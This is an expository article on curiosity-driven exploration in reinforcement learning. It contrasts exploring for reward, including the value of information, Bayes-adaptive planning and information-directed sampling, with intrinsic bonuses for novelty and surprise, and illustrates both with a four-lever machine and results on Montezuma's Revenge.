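# Curiosity aimed at an agent's own knowledge, and how it differs from exploring for reward

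## Environment, reward and what an agent knows

In research on artificial agents, curiosity is a drive that makes a program find things out. Computer scientists borrowed the word from psychology and have applied it to a range of methods since at least the early 1990s. Some of these methods help a program get a higher score by making it try things it would otherwise pass over, while others give it a reason to learn that does not depend on any score. Researchers still disagree about which methods should be called curiosity and whether the difference affects what a program does.

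*Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (Ady, Shariff and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of a reader with a favourite corner bookstore. The reader browses the shelves for something new, takes a book home, loses some sleep finishing it in less than a week, and returns hoping to find another. The reader keeps going back to the shop but never buys the same book twice, because they already know how it ends.

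The example leaves open whether such an agent is seeking a place, a payoff or a change in what it knows. All three descriptions fit the early visits, because the reader keeps going to one shop, enjoys reading, and finds that each book answers questions it has raised. The descriptions differ in how well they explain why the reader no longer wants a finished book, even though the book has not changed. The payoff may have changed because a familiar story gives less pleasure. In that case the payoff depends on what the reader knows, so an account of the agent has to include that knowledge.

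### Actions, situations and rewards

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with learning from the results of one's own actions, has standard terms for most of this. An agent is whatever chooses the actions, and its environment is everything outside it. Van Roy (2024), in the lecture notes *Foundations for Reinforcement Learning*, counts only the algorithm that makes the choices as the agent, so a robot's body is part of the environment. At each step the agent takes an action and the environment returns an observation. In Van Roy's example of an arcade game, a joystick with five positions and two buttons, each pressed or not, gives twenty possible actions, and the observation is the image on the screen one second later.

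The environment state is the situation the agent is in, as far as it affects what the agent's actions will do. In an example from Ady and colleagues, a step forward takes the reader in among the books if the shop door is open, but into the door if it is closed. An observation may reveal only part of this state, so a practical agent keeps a running summary of its situation. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (Lu, Van Roy and colleagues, 2021) calls this summary the situational state. For a simplified version of DQN, a neural network that learned to play arcade games, it is the last few images from the screen.

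Reward is a number that the agent tries to accumulate. Ady and colleagues follow the classical treatment, in which the environment sends this number along with the observation and the designer of the learning algorithm cannot change it. Lu and colleagues prefer to have the agent compute the number from what it observes, using a function that expresses which outcomes are desirable. The two conventions are equivalent for a game score, but the choice matters when an agent is to be rewarded for what it has learned, because the environment does not report that. Reward that comes from the task or the environment is called extrinsic reward.

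What the agent maximises is not the next reward but the return, a total over the future. The usual version discounts later rewards:

$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R_{t+k+1}$$

Here $R_{t+k+1}$ is the reward $k+1$ steps after time $t$, and the discount rate $\gamma$ is at least 0 and less than 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the reward on the next step counts in full, and a reward ten steps after that counts for about a third of its size. A steady reward of 1 at every step adds up to $1/(1-\gamma) = 10$.

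A policy is a rule that gives the probability of taking each action in each state. A value function gives the return the agent can expect from each state if it follows a certain policy from then on. An agent seldom has the true value function, so it keeps estimates and corrects them as it goes. In the simplest method, it moves its estimate for the state it has just left a little towards the reward it received plus the discounted estimate for the state it has reached. Since the agent prefers states with higher estimated value, these estimates also record its preferences.

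The formula for return has no term for what the agent knows. Knowledge matters only because the agent does not start with the best policy and has to discover it.

### What the agent knows

The knowledge state is what the agent has learned from its observations so far. Lu and colleagues call it the epistemic state and distinguish it from the situational state when they describe an agent's memory. Dong, Van Roy and Zhou make the same division in *Simple Agent, Complex Environment* (2021) and apply it to an agent that runs a service station with room for one customer. At each step the agent chooses fast or slow service. A customer pays one dollar on arrival, and fast service costs fifty cents a step while there is someone to serve.

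This agent records its situation as a single digit, 1 if a customer is present and 0 if not. Its knowledge consists of two tables, one estimating how much each kind of service is worth in each situation and the other counting how often the agent has tried it. The digit keeps switching between its two values, while the counts can only increase. In the simulation, slow service put off future customers, because arrivals depended on the longest service time among the last dozen people served. The agent eventually learned that fast service was worthwhile. Two simpler agents, which judged from the arrivals they saw under slow service or from small trials of fast service, never left the slow mode. The learning agent recorded a waiting customer the same way at the start of the simulation and late in it, but responded differently because its tables had changed.

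The single digit also doesn't capture the full environment state, which would have to include those recent service times. Both an agent's summary of its situation and its store of knowledge can leave out things that matter.

A belief state is a formal model of the knowledge state that assigns a probability to each thing the agent thinks may be true. The idea comes from the study of decisions under partial observation, where the agent cannot see the whole state. *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) credits it to a 1965 paper by Åström. Under partial observation, the probabilities cover the states the world might currently be in, given everything the agent has done and seen. *A Model Approximation Scheme for Planning in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains* adds that the belief state holds all the information from the past that bears on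 the choice of action, so the agent can plan without keeping its history. Belief states can also cover fixed facts about the world that the agent has yet to discover, such as the bias of a coin.

Van Roy's notes give the example of an agent that tosses a coin of unknown bias and starts by treating every bias as equally likely. After h heads in n tosses, the agent's probability that the next toss will be heads is (h + 1)/(n + 2). This is 1/2 before any toss and 4/5 after three heads in three tosses.

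Real agents rarely store their knowledge as a list of probabilities. The simplified DQN, for example, stores it in its network's weights and a record of recent experience. Lu and colleagues also point out that completely identifying a complex environment typically takes an infinite or very large number of bits, so an agent with limited memory has to choose what to learn and retain. The belief state is an idealisation, most trustworthy in toy problems where one can list every possibility.

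Van Roy distinguishes epistemic uncertainty, which observation can remove, from aleatoric uncertainty, which remains even when the agent knows exactly how the environment works. With the coin, uncertainty about the bias is epistemic, and uncertainty about each toss given the bias is aleatoric. He then shows that a modeller can instead treat the rule above, with its plus one and plus two, as a complete description of how the environment produces tosses. All the uncertainty is then aleatoric, yet every sequence of heads and tails has the same probability as before. Under this description, the agent has nothing left to learn about the environment, although its predictions still change with every toss. How much an agent has learned therefore depends on which facts the modeller decides there are to learn.

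### Uncertainty in bits

Entropy measures how uncertain an agent is about something. For an unknown quantity $X$ that can take several values $x$, each with a probability $P(x)$, the entropy is

$$H(X) = -\sum_x P(x)\log_2 P(x)$$

and its unit is the bit. For a fair coin that nobody has looked at yet, the two probabilities are both one half, the logarithm of each is minus one, and the sum comes to exactly one bit. A coin with two heads has an entropy of zero. An agent that is already 90 per cent sure of heads has an entropy of about 0.47 bits, so it has less to find out than an agent with no idea.

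Information gain is how much an observation reduces this uncertainty, measured as the entropy before the observation minus the entropy after. Looking at the fair coin reduces the entropy from one bit to zero, so the gain is one bit. To decide whether to make an observation, an agent uses the average gain over everything it might see. That average is never negative, though a single unexpected observation can leave the agent less sure.

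Information gain is always measured relative to some unknown quantity. Lu and colleagues take that quantity to be the environment, and treat learning as the reduction of uncertainty about how the environment works. A person who sees the result of tossing a coin they know is fair gains one bit about that toss but learns nothing about the coin. Information gain also does not account for usefulness, so one bit about where a treasure is counts the same as one bit about the colour of its chest.

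### Four levers

A machine with four levers illustrates these quantities together. The agent pulls one lever at each step, for as long as it likes. It knows everything about the machine except whether lever B is a paying lever or a dud and whether the card behind lever C is red or blue. It considers the two possibilities for each lever equally likely, and the two unknowns independent.

| Lever | What it pays | What it shows | Gain about the machine, first pull | Gain about the machine, later pulls |
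|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 every time | nothing | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| B | 1 every time, or 0 every time | nothing beyond the payment | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| C | nothing | a card that is always red or always blue | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| D | nothing | a fresh toss of a fair coin | 0 bits | 0 bits |

At the start, the agent's belief state covers four possible machines, since B either pays or is a dud and the card is either red or blue. Each machine has a probability of one quarter, so the entropy is two bits. Suppose the agent pulls B and receives 1. Two of the four machines are ruled out, the other two rise to one half each, and one bit of uncertainty remains. A pull of C would remove that bit, and the agent would then know exactly which machine it has. Further pulls of B would keep paying and further pulls of C would keep showing the same card, but neither would teach the agent anything.

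D is different because the agent can never be sure what the next toss will show. Before each pull it has one bit of uncertainty about the toss, which seeing the result removes, but the next toss is just as uncertain. The probabilities of the four machines stay the same throughout. This depends on the agent knowing that the coin is fair. If the coin might be biased, the agent could learn a little about it from each toss.

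At a discount rate of 0.9, an agent that pulls only A collects a return of 6. An agent that pulls only B collects either 10 or 0, with an expected return of 5 before its first pull. C and D never give extrinsic reward.

Pulling a lever doesn't change the machine, so its environment state is the same at every step. If the agent's behaviour changes between pulls, the cause must be something it has learned, its memory of earlier pulls, or randomness in its policy. This makes the levers convenient for studying what an agent seeks. Levers B and C offer the same amount of information but very different rewards, while C and D offer the same reward but differ in whether there is anything lasting to learn.

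Researchers have given four accounts of why an agent should choose one lever over another. The first treats exploration, meaning the choice of actions whose results the agent cannot yet foresee, as a means to extrinsic reward. Lu and colleagues take a similar view, describing bits of information as means and not ends. The second gives the agent an intrinsic reward, a reward-like number that it computes for itself, whenever it meets something new or surprising. The third is closely related but bases the intrinsic reward on learning, for example on how fast the agent's predictions improve. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) traces how researchers moved from rewarding surprise to rewarding learning. The fourth, which Ady and colleagues defend, treats curiosity as the pursuit of one particular answer. They name five properties that a machine with such curiosity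 should have.

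## The view that exploration serves reward

An agent that cares only about extrinsic reward still has a reason to seek information, because it can choose better when it knows more. It should seek a piece of information when it expects to gain more reward by knowing it than it gives up by looking. In small problems an agent can calculate both amounts exactly, and the calculation predicts much behaviour that an onlooker might call curious.

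### What a piece of information is worth

In a 1966 paper, "Information Value Theory" (reprinted in Howard and Matheson's 1984 *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*), the Stanford engineer Ronald Howard showed how to put a price on information. To illustrate why bits are a poor guide to decisions, he noted that if a person is as likely to lose everything on the stock market as to eat whale steak for supper, news of either event carries the same number of bits.

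Howard imagined a clairvoyant who offers to reveal one unknown quantity. The value of information is the reward an agent can expect with the clairvoyant's help, minus the reward it can expect without it:

$$\text{value of knowing } X = \sum_x P(x)\,\max_a \mathbb{E}[R \mid a, x] \;-\; \max_a \mathbb{E}[R \mid a]$$

In the first term, the agent hears the answer $x$ and then picks the best action $a$ for it. In the second, it has to pick one action for all possible answers. The agent calculates this before hearing anything, so it averages over what the clairvoyant might reveal. No real experiment can tell the agent more about $X$ than a clairvoyant, so the result is the most that any experiment on $X$ could be worth.

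In Howard's example, a company bids for a contract. Its cost is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the lowest rival bid anywhere from 0 to 2. The company's best bid is 1.25, which gives an expected profit of 27/96. Learning its own cost would add only 1/96, while learning the lowest rival bid would add 27/96, doubling the expected profit. Yet the rival bid is only a little more uncertain, because its range is twice as wide and pinning it down to the same precision takes one more bit. A company that knows the rival bid can bid just below it, or stay out if it is too low, whereas a company that knows only its own cost still has to guess what will win. Learning both adds 29/96, slightly more than the sum of the separate gains.

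The same calculation applies to the four levers. With one pull left, the agent's best choice is A, which pays 0.6. If a clairvoyant first revealed whether B pays, the agent would collect 1 from B half the time and 0.6 from A otherwise, an average of 0.8, so this information is worth 0.2. Learning the colour of the card behind C also gives the agent one bit, but that bit is worth nothing because the agent would pull the same lever either way. Knowing the next toss of D's coin is worthless for the same reason.

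### Planning over situations and beliefs

An agent has to use some of its actions to get information, and how much the information is worth depends on what the agent can do afterwards. Reinforcement learning usually models a task as a Markov decision process, in which the probabilities of each next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. An agent that does not know those probabilities cannot plan with the model directly. *Optimal learning* (Duff, 2002) dealt with this by making the agent's uncertainty part of the state. Each "hyperstate" pairs the environment state with the belief state, and the resulting model is a Bayes-adaptive decision process.

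If $s$ is the environment state and $b$ the belief state, the best return the agent can expect is

$$V(s,b) = \max_a \; \mathbb{E}\big[\,R + \gamma\, V(s',b') \;\big|\; s,b,a\,\big]$$

For each action, the agent considers every outcome its current belief allows. Each outcome brings a reward $R$, a new environment state $s'$ and a new belief $b'$, which the agent computes with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in light of evidence. The agent adds the reward to the value of the pair $(s', b')$, discounted by $\gamma$, averages this sum over the possible outcomes, and chooses the action with the highest average. This calculation includes no bonus for learning, so learning raises an action's value only if the new belief leads to better choices later. As Wang, Lizotte and colleagues (2005) put it in *Bayesian Sparse Sampling for On-line Reward Optimization*, a reduction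 in uncertainty "is not valued for its own sake".

In the lever machine, only the agent's belief changes. With two pulls left, an agent that pulls A twice collects 1.2. If it pulls B first, it expects 0.5 from that pull. Half the time B pays, and the agent pulls it again for 1. Otherwise it switches to A for 0.6. The expected total is 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.3, so it tries B first. The table extends this calculation to longer runs, without discounting. Its last column gives the minimum probability of B being a paying lever that makes a first pull of it worthwhile.

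| Pulls left | A every time | B first, then the better lever | B must be at least this likely to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 60% |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 43% |
| 10 | 6.0 | 7.7 | 13% |
| 100 | 60.0 | 79.7 | 1.5% |

The agent explores more readily the more pulls it has left to use what it learns, and on its last pull it does not explore. If B pays, the agent keeps pulling it long after it has stopped learning anything. It never pulls C or D, however many pulls it has, because each pull would give up a payment without improving any later choice.

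A small change to the machine would make C worth choosing. Suppose the card is red exactly when B is a paying lever, and a dud B charges the agent 5 instead of paying nothing. With ten pulls left, pulling only A brings 6, trying B first brings an expected 5.2, and looking at the card first brings an expected 7.2. The agent therefore gives up one payment from A to look at the card. So an agent that serves only reward can do things purely to find something out, provided the answer affects what it does next.

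An agent may also have to travel to get information. Lu and colleagues describe an environment where the agent reaches an unknown reward only by choosing the same action many times in a row, while each step on the way offers a known reward for turning aside. Only one bit is unknown, but the agent learns nothing about it until the end of the route. Agents that explore by occasionally acting at random miss an amount of reward that grows exponentially with the length of the route. An agent that plans over pairs of state and belief takes into account what it will believe on arrival, and sets out if the reward it expects from the information makes the trip worthwhile.

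### What exact planning costs

The lever machine has only nine belief states, because the agent may know that B pays, know that it is a dud, or not know, and the same three possibilities apply to the card. If each of the four levers instead pays 1 with its own unknown probability, the belief state depends on how often each lever has paid and failed to pay, and after a hundred pulls there are about 26 billion possible sets of tallies. The growth is faster in richer environments, where Duff found that the number of hyperstates rises exponentially with how far ahead the agent plans. Duff and Barto had already called the optimal learning problem intractable in *Local Bandit Approximation for Optimal Learning Problems*.

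The best-known exception is the bandit problem, in which an agent chooses among slot-machine levers and pulling one reveals nothing about the others. Gittins showed that an agent with discounted rewards can score each lever separately and pull the one with the highest score. A lever's score is the steady payment that would be as attractive as the lever. At a discount rate of 0.9, B's score is about 0.91, so the agent would try B even if A paid 0.9 every time, although the expected payment from a first pull of B is only 0.5. Wang and colleagues note that reinforcement learning has made little use of the method, because actions in most tasks are not independent in this way.

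Other problems need shortcuts, and some shortcuts remove the reason to explore. One, which *EUBRL* (2025) describes as simple but effective, is to hold the belief fixed while planning. An agent that did only this with the levers would expect every future pull to return 0.6 from A and 0.5 from B, so it would never try B. It needs another incentive to explore what it does not know, and *EUBRL* uses the agent's epistemic uncertainty to direct its exploration.

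Another shortcut scores each action by its expected reward plus the value of learning exactly how good that action is. With one pull left, B scores 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7 and beats A. Choosing B is a mistake, because the agent has no later pull on which to use what it learns.

A third method considers only the value of the next observation. Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *Learning to Optimize via Information-Directed Sampling*, show how this can fail, using an example with two levers. The first pays 1 half the time. The second pays 1 either three quarters of the time or one quarter of the time, and the agent gives the better case a probability of, say, one fifth. A single payment from the second lever would raise that probability to 3/7, which is too low to change the agent's choice. The value of one observation is therefore zero, and the agent never tries the second lever, even with unlimited time.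 Two payments in a row would raise the probability to 9/13, and the agent would switch to the second lever. Planning over whole sequences of beliefs accounts for the fact that several observations can be valuable together even when no single one is.

Wang and colleagues kept the planning but simulated fewer futures. Their agent simulates possible sequences of actions and results, updates its belief along each one, and uses that belief to decide which sequences to look at further. More recent methods use neural networks for part of this computation. In *VariBASed*, De Vries, He and colleagues (2026) trained a network on many sampled environments to turn an agent's history directly into an approximate belief. A planner then simulated a limited number of futures, updating the belief along each one. The agent returned to a starting position after each episode but kept its belief until the underlying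 task changed. In a grid with a hidden goal, the trained agent was reliably going to the goal tile by the fifth and sixth episodes.

Planning up to four steps ahead with 32 simulated futures clearly helped in the grid, but in the other test, finding the best value of an unknown function, simulating more futures made the agent slightly worse. De Vries and colleagues suspect that simulating fewer futures added noise, which led the agent to collect more varied data. If so, some of the useful exploration came from calculation error rather than planning. Both tests were small, and the comparison method failed to learn, perhaps because of poor tuning.

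*Reflect-then-Plan* (2025) is for agents that have learned a policy from recorded data. It approximates the agent's belief about how its environment works and uses that belief to plan. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) adds explicit belief tracking to planners built on language models. It requires a model of how the environment behaves and what the agent will observe. If that model is uncertain, the belief must also cover the possible models, and exact updating becomes intractable outside special cases. The approximations have improved since Duff, but they are still necessary.

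### Choosing which bits to seek

Lu and colleagues start from the same objective but concentrate on which information an agent should seek. An agent that seeks information to earn reward has to weigh the reward it gives up to get each bit against the reward that bit later brings, whereas an engineer designing a communication channel tries to send as many bits per second as possible.

They call the danger of neglecting this the "curse of curiosity". A complex environment holds more bits than any agent can collect, so an agent that tried to learn everything might spend its whole life on irrelevant ones. Their example is the noisy-TV problem, in which an agent looking for novelty keeps watching a screen of meaningless images. They use "curiosity-driven" to mean this indiscriminate collecting, which is narrower than the word's meaning in psychology.

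Instead they give the agent a learning target, a function of the environment that takes few bits to learn and is enough for good behaviour. With thousands of levers, the target might be any lever that gives nearly as much reward as the best. In their simulation of 5,000 levers over 1,000 steps, loosening the standard for "nearly" at first reduced the reward the agent missed, because it spent less time searching. Beyond a certain point the agent missed more reward again, because it settled for poor levers. For the four-lever machine, the natural target is whether A or B is better, which is only one of the machine's two bits.

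Information-directed sampling, which Russo and Van Roy introduced and Lu and colleagues extended, turns this into a rule for choosing actions. Regret is the reward an agent misses by not taking the best action. At each step the agent chooses the probabilities $\pi$ of its actions so as to minimise

$$\Psi(\pi) = \frac{\Delta(\pi)^2}{g(\pi)}$$

where $\Delta(\pi)$ is the regret it expects on this step and $g(\pi)$ is the number of bits it expects to gain about which action is best. An agent that knew the machine would collect 0.8 on average per pull, so A has an expected regret of 0.2 and B of 0.3. A reveals nothing, which makes its ratio infinite. B reveals the whole bit, for a ratio of 0.09, and mixing in any of the other levers only raises that figure. The agent pulls B once and then stays with whichever of A and B has turned out better. C has a regret of 0.8 and reveals nothing about which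 lever is best, even though it reveals a full bit about the machine.

Lu and colleagues prove that such an agent's total regret is at most the square root of the product of the bits in the target and the sum of these ratios over time, plus any regret that would remain once it knew the target. For the levers, this bound is √(1 × 0.09) = 0.3, which equals the regret from the one exploratory pull.

Information-directed sampling can also choose an action that is certain not to be the best. Russo and Van Roy give an example with many options, only one of which gives a reward of 1, and an extra action whose reward is always smaller but reveals which option that is. Two popular methods only try actions that might be the best, so they skip the extra action and have to test the options one at a time. Information-directed sampling takes the extra action immediately. It is still only a substitute for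 full planning, and it ignores how many steps are left. With a single pull remaining, it would choose B over A and get 0.1 less reward on average. Russo and Van Roy designed it for long runs, where this matters little.

Thompson sampling is one of the two methods that fail to use the extra action. The agent draws one possible environment at random from its belief and takes the action that would be best in it. With the levers, it pulls A or B with equal probability until it has tried B. A version for neural networks keeps several value estimates and follows one of them, chosen at random, for a while. Lu and colleagues put the record of that choice in the algorithmic state, which is separate from both the situational and the epistemic state. The algorithmic state holds data that the agent keeps for later computations and that does not represent the environment or past observations. Such an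 agent may switch from A to B without learning anything in between, because it has drawn a different estimate.

### What the reward leaves out

More computing power would not make the reward-seeking agent look at C's card. The agent ignores the card under the exact plan, as it does under the approximations, because none of its future reward depends on the colour.

For many purposes this is an advantage. Russo and Van Roy describe a shop that can show a customer as many products as it likes. Showing all of them is always best, since the customer then picks a favourite. A system with a large enough reward for learning about the customer would withhold the favourite, and then the second favourite, to learn how the customer ranks the rest. The customer would get worse choices, and the system would have no use for the ranking.

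A defender of the view can also say that apparently useless facts often turn out to be useful, and that a good agent would allow for this. Suppose the agent believes there is a one in ten chance that a later task will give a reward of 30 for naming the colour of the card. Knowing the colour instead of guessing is then worth 1.5, which is more than any single pull can give, so with enough pulls the agent will look. Lu and colleagues make the related point that agents facing many tasks can benefit from learning to make predictions that will be useful in different ways over time. Much of what people call idle curiosity might be sensible preparation of this sort.

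The argument works only if the agent's belief already gives the later task some probability. Otherwise the agent gives the card no value, just as an agent certain that B is a dud will never test it. De Vries and colleagues list the need to specify a reasonable starting belief among the obstacles to exact methods. In practice the designer supplies both that belief and the reward, which together determine which questions are worth asking. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) replaces the running total of reward with the probability of satisfying a formal requirement, such as reaching one place without ever entering another. The agent still plans over pairs of situation and belief, and it would look at the card only if the colour affected its chance of meeting the requirement.

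## The view that curiosity is a bonus for new or surprising situations

Designers can give an agent an intrinsic reward for meeting something new or surprising, which can get it to look at the card behind lever C even when it has no use for the colour. The agent learns to collect this reward like any other. *Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019), which proposed a rival method, called this the dominant approach to tasks where extrinsic reward is rare.

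### Three ways to compute the bonus

After each action the agent works out an intrinsic reward from the new observation and from what it has stored about earlier ones, and learns from the sum

$$r_t = r^e_t + \beta\, r^i_t$$

where $r^e_t$ is the extrinsic reward, $r^i_t$ the intrinsic reward or bonus, and $\beta$ a weight the designer chooses. Because the agent maximises a return over many steps, it learns to head for situations that lead to a bonus later. Finally it updates its store, so the same situation usually earns less next time. Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish methods that add a bonus to extrinsic reward from methods that explore without using extrinsic reward at all. For the second kind, the designer can simply drop the first term.

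The simplest bonus depends on a count of visits. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016) builds on a 2008 method by Strehl and Littman, which gives an action a bonus proportional to $1/\sqrt{N}$ after $N$ tries in the same state. After four tries the bonus is half what it was after one, and after a hundred it is a tenth. The error in an average of $N$ random outcomes shrinks at the same rate, so the bonus follows the remaining uncertainty about what the action leads to.

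Counting fails when observations are images, because the same image hardly ever appears twice. Bellemare and colleagues therefore use a model that gives every image a probability. If $p$ is the probability of an image before the model learns from it and $p'$ the probability afterwards, the image has a "pseudo-count" of

$$\hat{N} = \frac{p\,(1-p')}{p'-p}$$

If one more sighting of an image raises its estimated probability from 0.02 to 0.03, its pseudo-count is about 2. If the probability rises only to 0.0201, the pseudo-count is about 196. An image that resembles many earlier ones can have a high pseudo-count the first time it appears.

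Prediction error is another source of bonuses. The agent predicts what its action will lead to and receives a reward in proportion to its mistake. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, argue against predicting every pixel, since an agent watching leaves in a breeze would always be wrong about them and would never lose interest. Their agent makes its predictions in a learned feature space, a short numerical summary of each image. One network receives the summaries from before and after an action and has to work out which action the agent took. This training gives the summary a reason to keep whatever the agent's actions affect, and no reason to keep the leaves. A second network predicts the next summary from the current one and the action. The bonus is

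$$r^i_t = \frac{\eta}{2}\,\big\lVert \hat{\phi}(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_{t+1}) \big\rVert^2$$

where $\phi(s_{t+1})$ is the summary of the next image, $\hat{\phi}(s_{t+1})$ the prediction of it, and $\eta$ a scaling factor.

*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) introduced a method that computes the bonus without predicting the future. A network with fixed random weights turns each observation into a list of numbers. A second network learns to reproduce those numbers for the observations the agent collects, and its error is the bonus. The error tends to be small for observations like those the second network has trained on and larger for unfamiliar ones. *RLeXplore* (2024) groups the method with count-based bonuses because its error correlates with visit counts.

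Burda and colleagues also estimate the intrinsic and extrinsic returns separately and add the estimates. Their extrinsic return stops when the game ends, but the intrinsic return continues into the next game. If the intrinsic return stopped too, the agent would be too cautious to attempt a risky jump towards a secret room. Continuing the extrinsic return would let the agent collect an easy reward near the start, lose on purpose and repeat this for ever.

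### What the bonuses achieved

Pathak and colleagues tested their agent in a maze built on the game Doom, where the only reward was for finding a vest. Starting 270 steps away, an agent without the bonus never found the vest, while the agent with the bonus learned to find it every time. From 350 steps away, the agent with the bonus reached a perfect score in two thirds of the runs. With the bonus as its only reward, an agent learned to cross more than 30 per cent of the first level of Super Mario Bros.

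The best-known test was Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which rewards can be hundreds of steps apart. Before 2016 most published agents scored close to zero. With pseudo-counts, Bellemare and colleagues' agent learned to get through 15 of the 24 rooms on the first level, and one run reached 6,600 points. Random network distillation then passed the average human score. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues later did far better in *First return, then explore* (2020) with Go-Explore, which keeps an archive of places it has reached instead of giving a bonus. The first four scores in the table come from Burda and colleagues and the last two from Ecoffet and colleagues.

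| Player of Montezuma's Revenge | Average score |
|---|---|
| Agent with no bonus | 2,497 |
| Agent with a bonus for errors in predicting the next observation | 400 |
| Agent with random network distillation | 8,152 |
| Average human | 4,753 |
| Go-Explore, without knowledge of the game | 43,791 |
| Go-Explore, with position, room, level and keys picked out for it | 1,731,645 |

The last figure is above the human world record of 1.2 million. Go-Explore replaced bonuses as the leading method for this game, but researchers still develop them. *Integrating Novelty and Surprise for Experience Prioritization and Exploration* (2026) adds two bonuses together, one for images that a network reconstructs badly and one for errors in predicting what happens next.

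Burda and colleagues found that their bonus was too small to teach the agent to save keys. Finishing the first level requires opening two final doors, but there are only four keys for six doors, so the player must leave two easier doors shut even though opening them would bring an immediate reward. The agent stumbled on this strategy only occasionally. Once it had collected the rewards it knew how to get, it often spent its time jumping back and forth over a moving skull. Burda and colleagues suggest that such dangerous moments still counted as novel because they were rare in the agent's experience.

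### The four levers

The lever machine never changes state, so a count bonus has to count pulls of each lever. An agent that receives only this bonus always pulls the lever it has pulled least, so each lever gets a quarter of the pulls. Extrinsic reward changes the proportions. Suppose the agent adds each lever's average payment to a bonus of $5/\sqrt{N}$ after $N$ pulls, and B turns out to pay 1. The agent keeps going back to C and D until it has pulled each of them 25 times, when their bonus has fallen to 1. A gets about 157 pulls, and B gets the rest. The agent sees C's card on its first pull of C and learns nothing from the other 24.

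A prediction-error bonus of one unit per bit of surprise, by contrast, gives the agent nothing for pulling A, one unit for the first pull of B and of C but nothing for later pulls, and one unit for every pull of D. An agent with only this bonus may try B and C once, but from then on it pulls D. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) point out in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* that even an agent with a perfect model of its environment would seek out the most random transitions. When extrinsic reward is added, the agent's choice depends on the weight of the bonus. If a bit of surprise is worth more than 1, the agent prefers D even to a B that pays.

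Random network distillation avoids this because it scores the observation rather than the guess. Heads and tails soon become familiar, and the bonus for D fades along with the bonuses for the other levers. Pathak and colleagues' feature space may also remove the bonus for D. Heads and tails both show that the agent pulled D, so the features need not distinguish them. But red and blue both show that the agent pulled C, so the features can also leave out the card's colour, which is the only lasting fact the agent could learn from C.

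### The case for a bonus

Bonuses take little computation. Random network distillation needs one pass through a network for each batch of observations, and it works with any method that improves a policy directly. Burda and colleagues ran prediction-error agents in 54 environments without any extrinsic reward. With the feature space of Pathak and colleagues, the agents scored higher than random play in 75 per cent of the Atari games. In a few games the curious agent did worse than random play. In Breakout, the player knocks out bricks with a ball, and the pattern of bricks becomes harder to predict as more disappear, so an agent looking for surprise also collects points. Burda and colleagues suggest that game designers arrange their games to reward a player's curiosity, so these results may not carry over to other environments.

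One pull of lever B is enough to learn its reward, but most rewards vary, which is an argument for making the agent return to places it has already seen. If a lever gives a reward of 1 with an unknown probability, the typical error in the agent's estimate can be as large as 0.25 after four pulls and 0.05 after a hundred. A bonus that shrinks slowly brings the agent back often enough to estimate such averages. Bellemare and colleagues prove that the information gained from a visit is at most one divided by the pseudo-count, so it shrinks faster than their bonus does. Kolter and Ng had already shown that no bonus that shrinks this fast can guarantee nearly optimal behaviour. Bellemare and colleagues conclude that an agent rewarded only for the information it gains at each step explores too little.

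This argument applies to averages, not to single facts. The reader with the favourite bookstore can find out how a book ends by reading it once.

### Noise that never becomes predictable

Lever D is a small version of the noisy-TV problem. In their large-scale study, Burda and colleagues put a television in a maze with nine rooms and gave the agent an action that switched it to a random channel. Agents learned to reach the goal far more slowly with the television there, although with enough training they sometimes reached it consistently.

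The same thing can happen without a television. In the test version of Montezuma's Revenge, the game sometimes repeats the player's last action at random. The agent with the prediction-error bonus moved back and forth between two rooms because, at the boundary, it could never predict whether its next step would take it across. This is the agent that averaged 400 points, far fewer than the agent with no bonus.

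Burda and colleagues explain that prediction error is worth rewarding when it comes from lack of experience, but that random events, missing information and poor learning also keep it high. Random network distillation removes the randomness from the prediction target by making it a fixed function of what the agent has just seen. This works for a coin toss, which has only two outcomes, but it works less well when noise keeps producing observations unlike any before.

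Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, tested this with a simulated car on a hill. They added an action that froze the car and showed the agent random numbers, then measured how much of the range of positions and speeds each agent visited. Adding this action reduced coverage from 45.5 to 28.0 per cent with random network distillation, and from 90.9 to 12.8 per cent with prediction error in the feature space of Pathak and colleagues. Their own method, which rewards learning progress, fell only from 76.5 to 67.0 per cent. It had the highest coverage of the seven methods with noise, but four others had higher coverage without it, so resistance to noise seems to reduce exploration when there is no noise. Each figure is an average of only five runs.

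### Bonuses that run out

A bonus for novelty disappears as the agent collects it. Ecoffet and colleagues call one consequence detachment, and illustrate it with an agent that starts each game between two mazes. By chance it explores half of the west maze, collecting the bonus as it goes. Then it happens to enter the east maze, where there is enough bonus to lead it through the whole maze. The unexplored half of the west maze still holds bonus, but the path to it no longer does, and the agent has probably forgotten the way.

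Pathak and colleagues found a related failure. They took an agent that had learned on the first level of Super Mario Bros. and trained it further on the third level, still with only the curiosity bonus. The agent could not get past a difficult point, and everything before that point no longer earned it a bonus. The extra training reduced its average distance from 319 to 97.

Go-Explore addresses detachment by recording where the agent has been. In the version that uses no knowledge of the game, the program shrinks each screen to an 11-by-8-pixel grey image with eight brightness levels, and treats screens that give the same image as one place. It stores each new place in an archive, together with the actions that led there. It then picks a place from the archive, returns there without exploring on the way, and takes random actions from there. A later phase trains a policy that can repeat the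 best routes even when the game includes random events.

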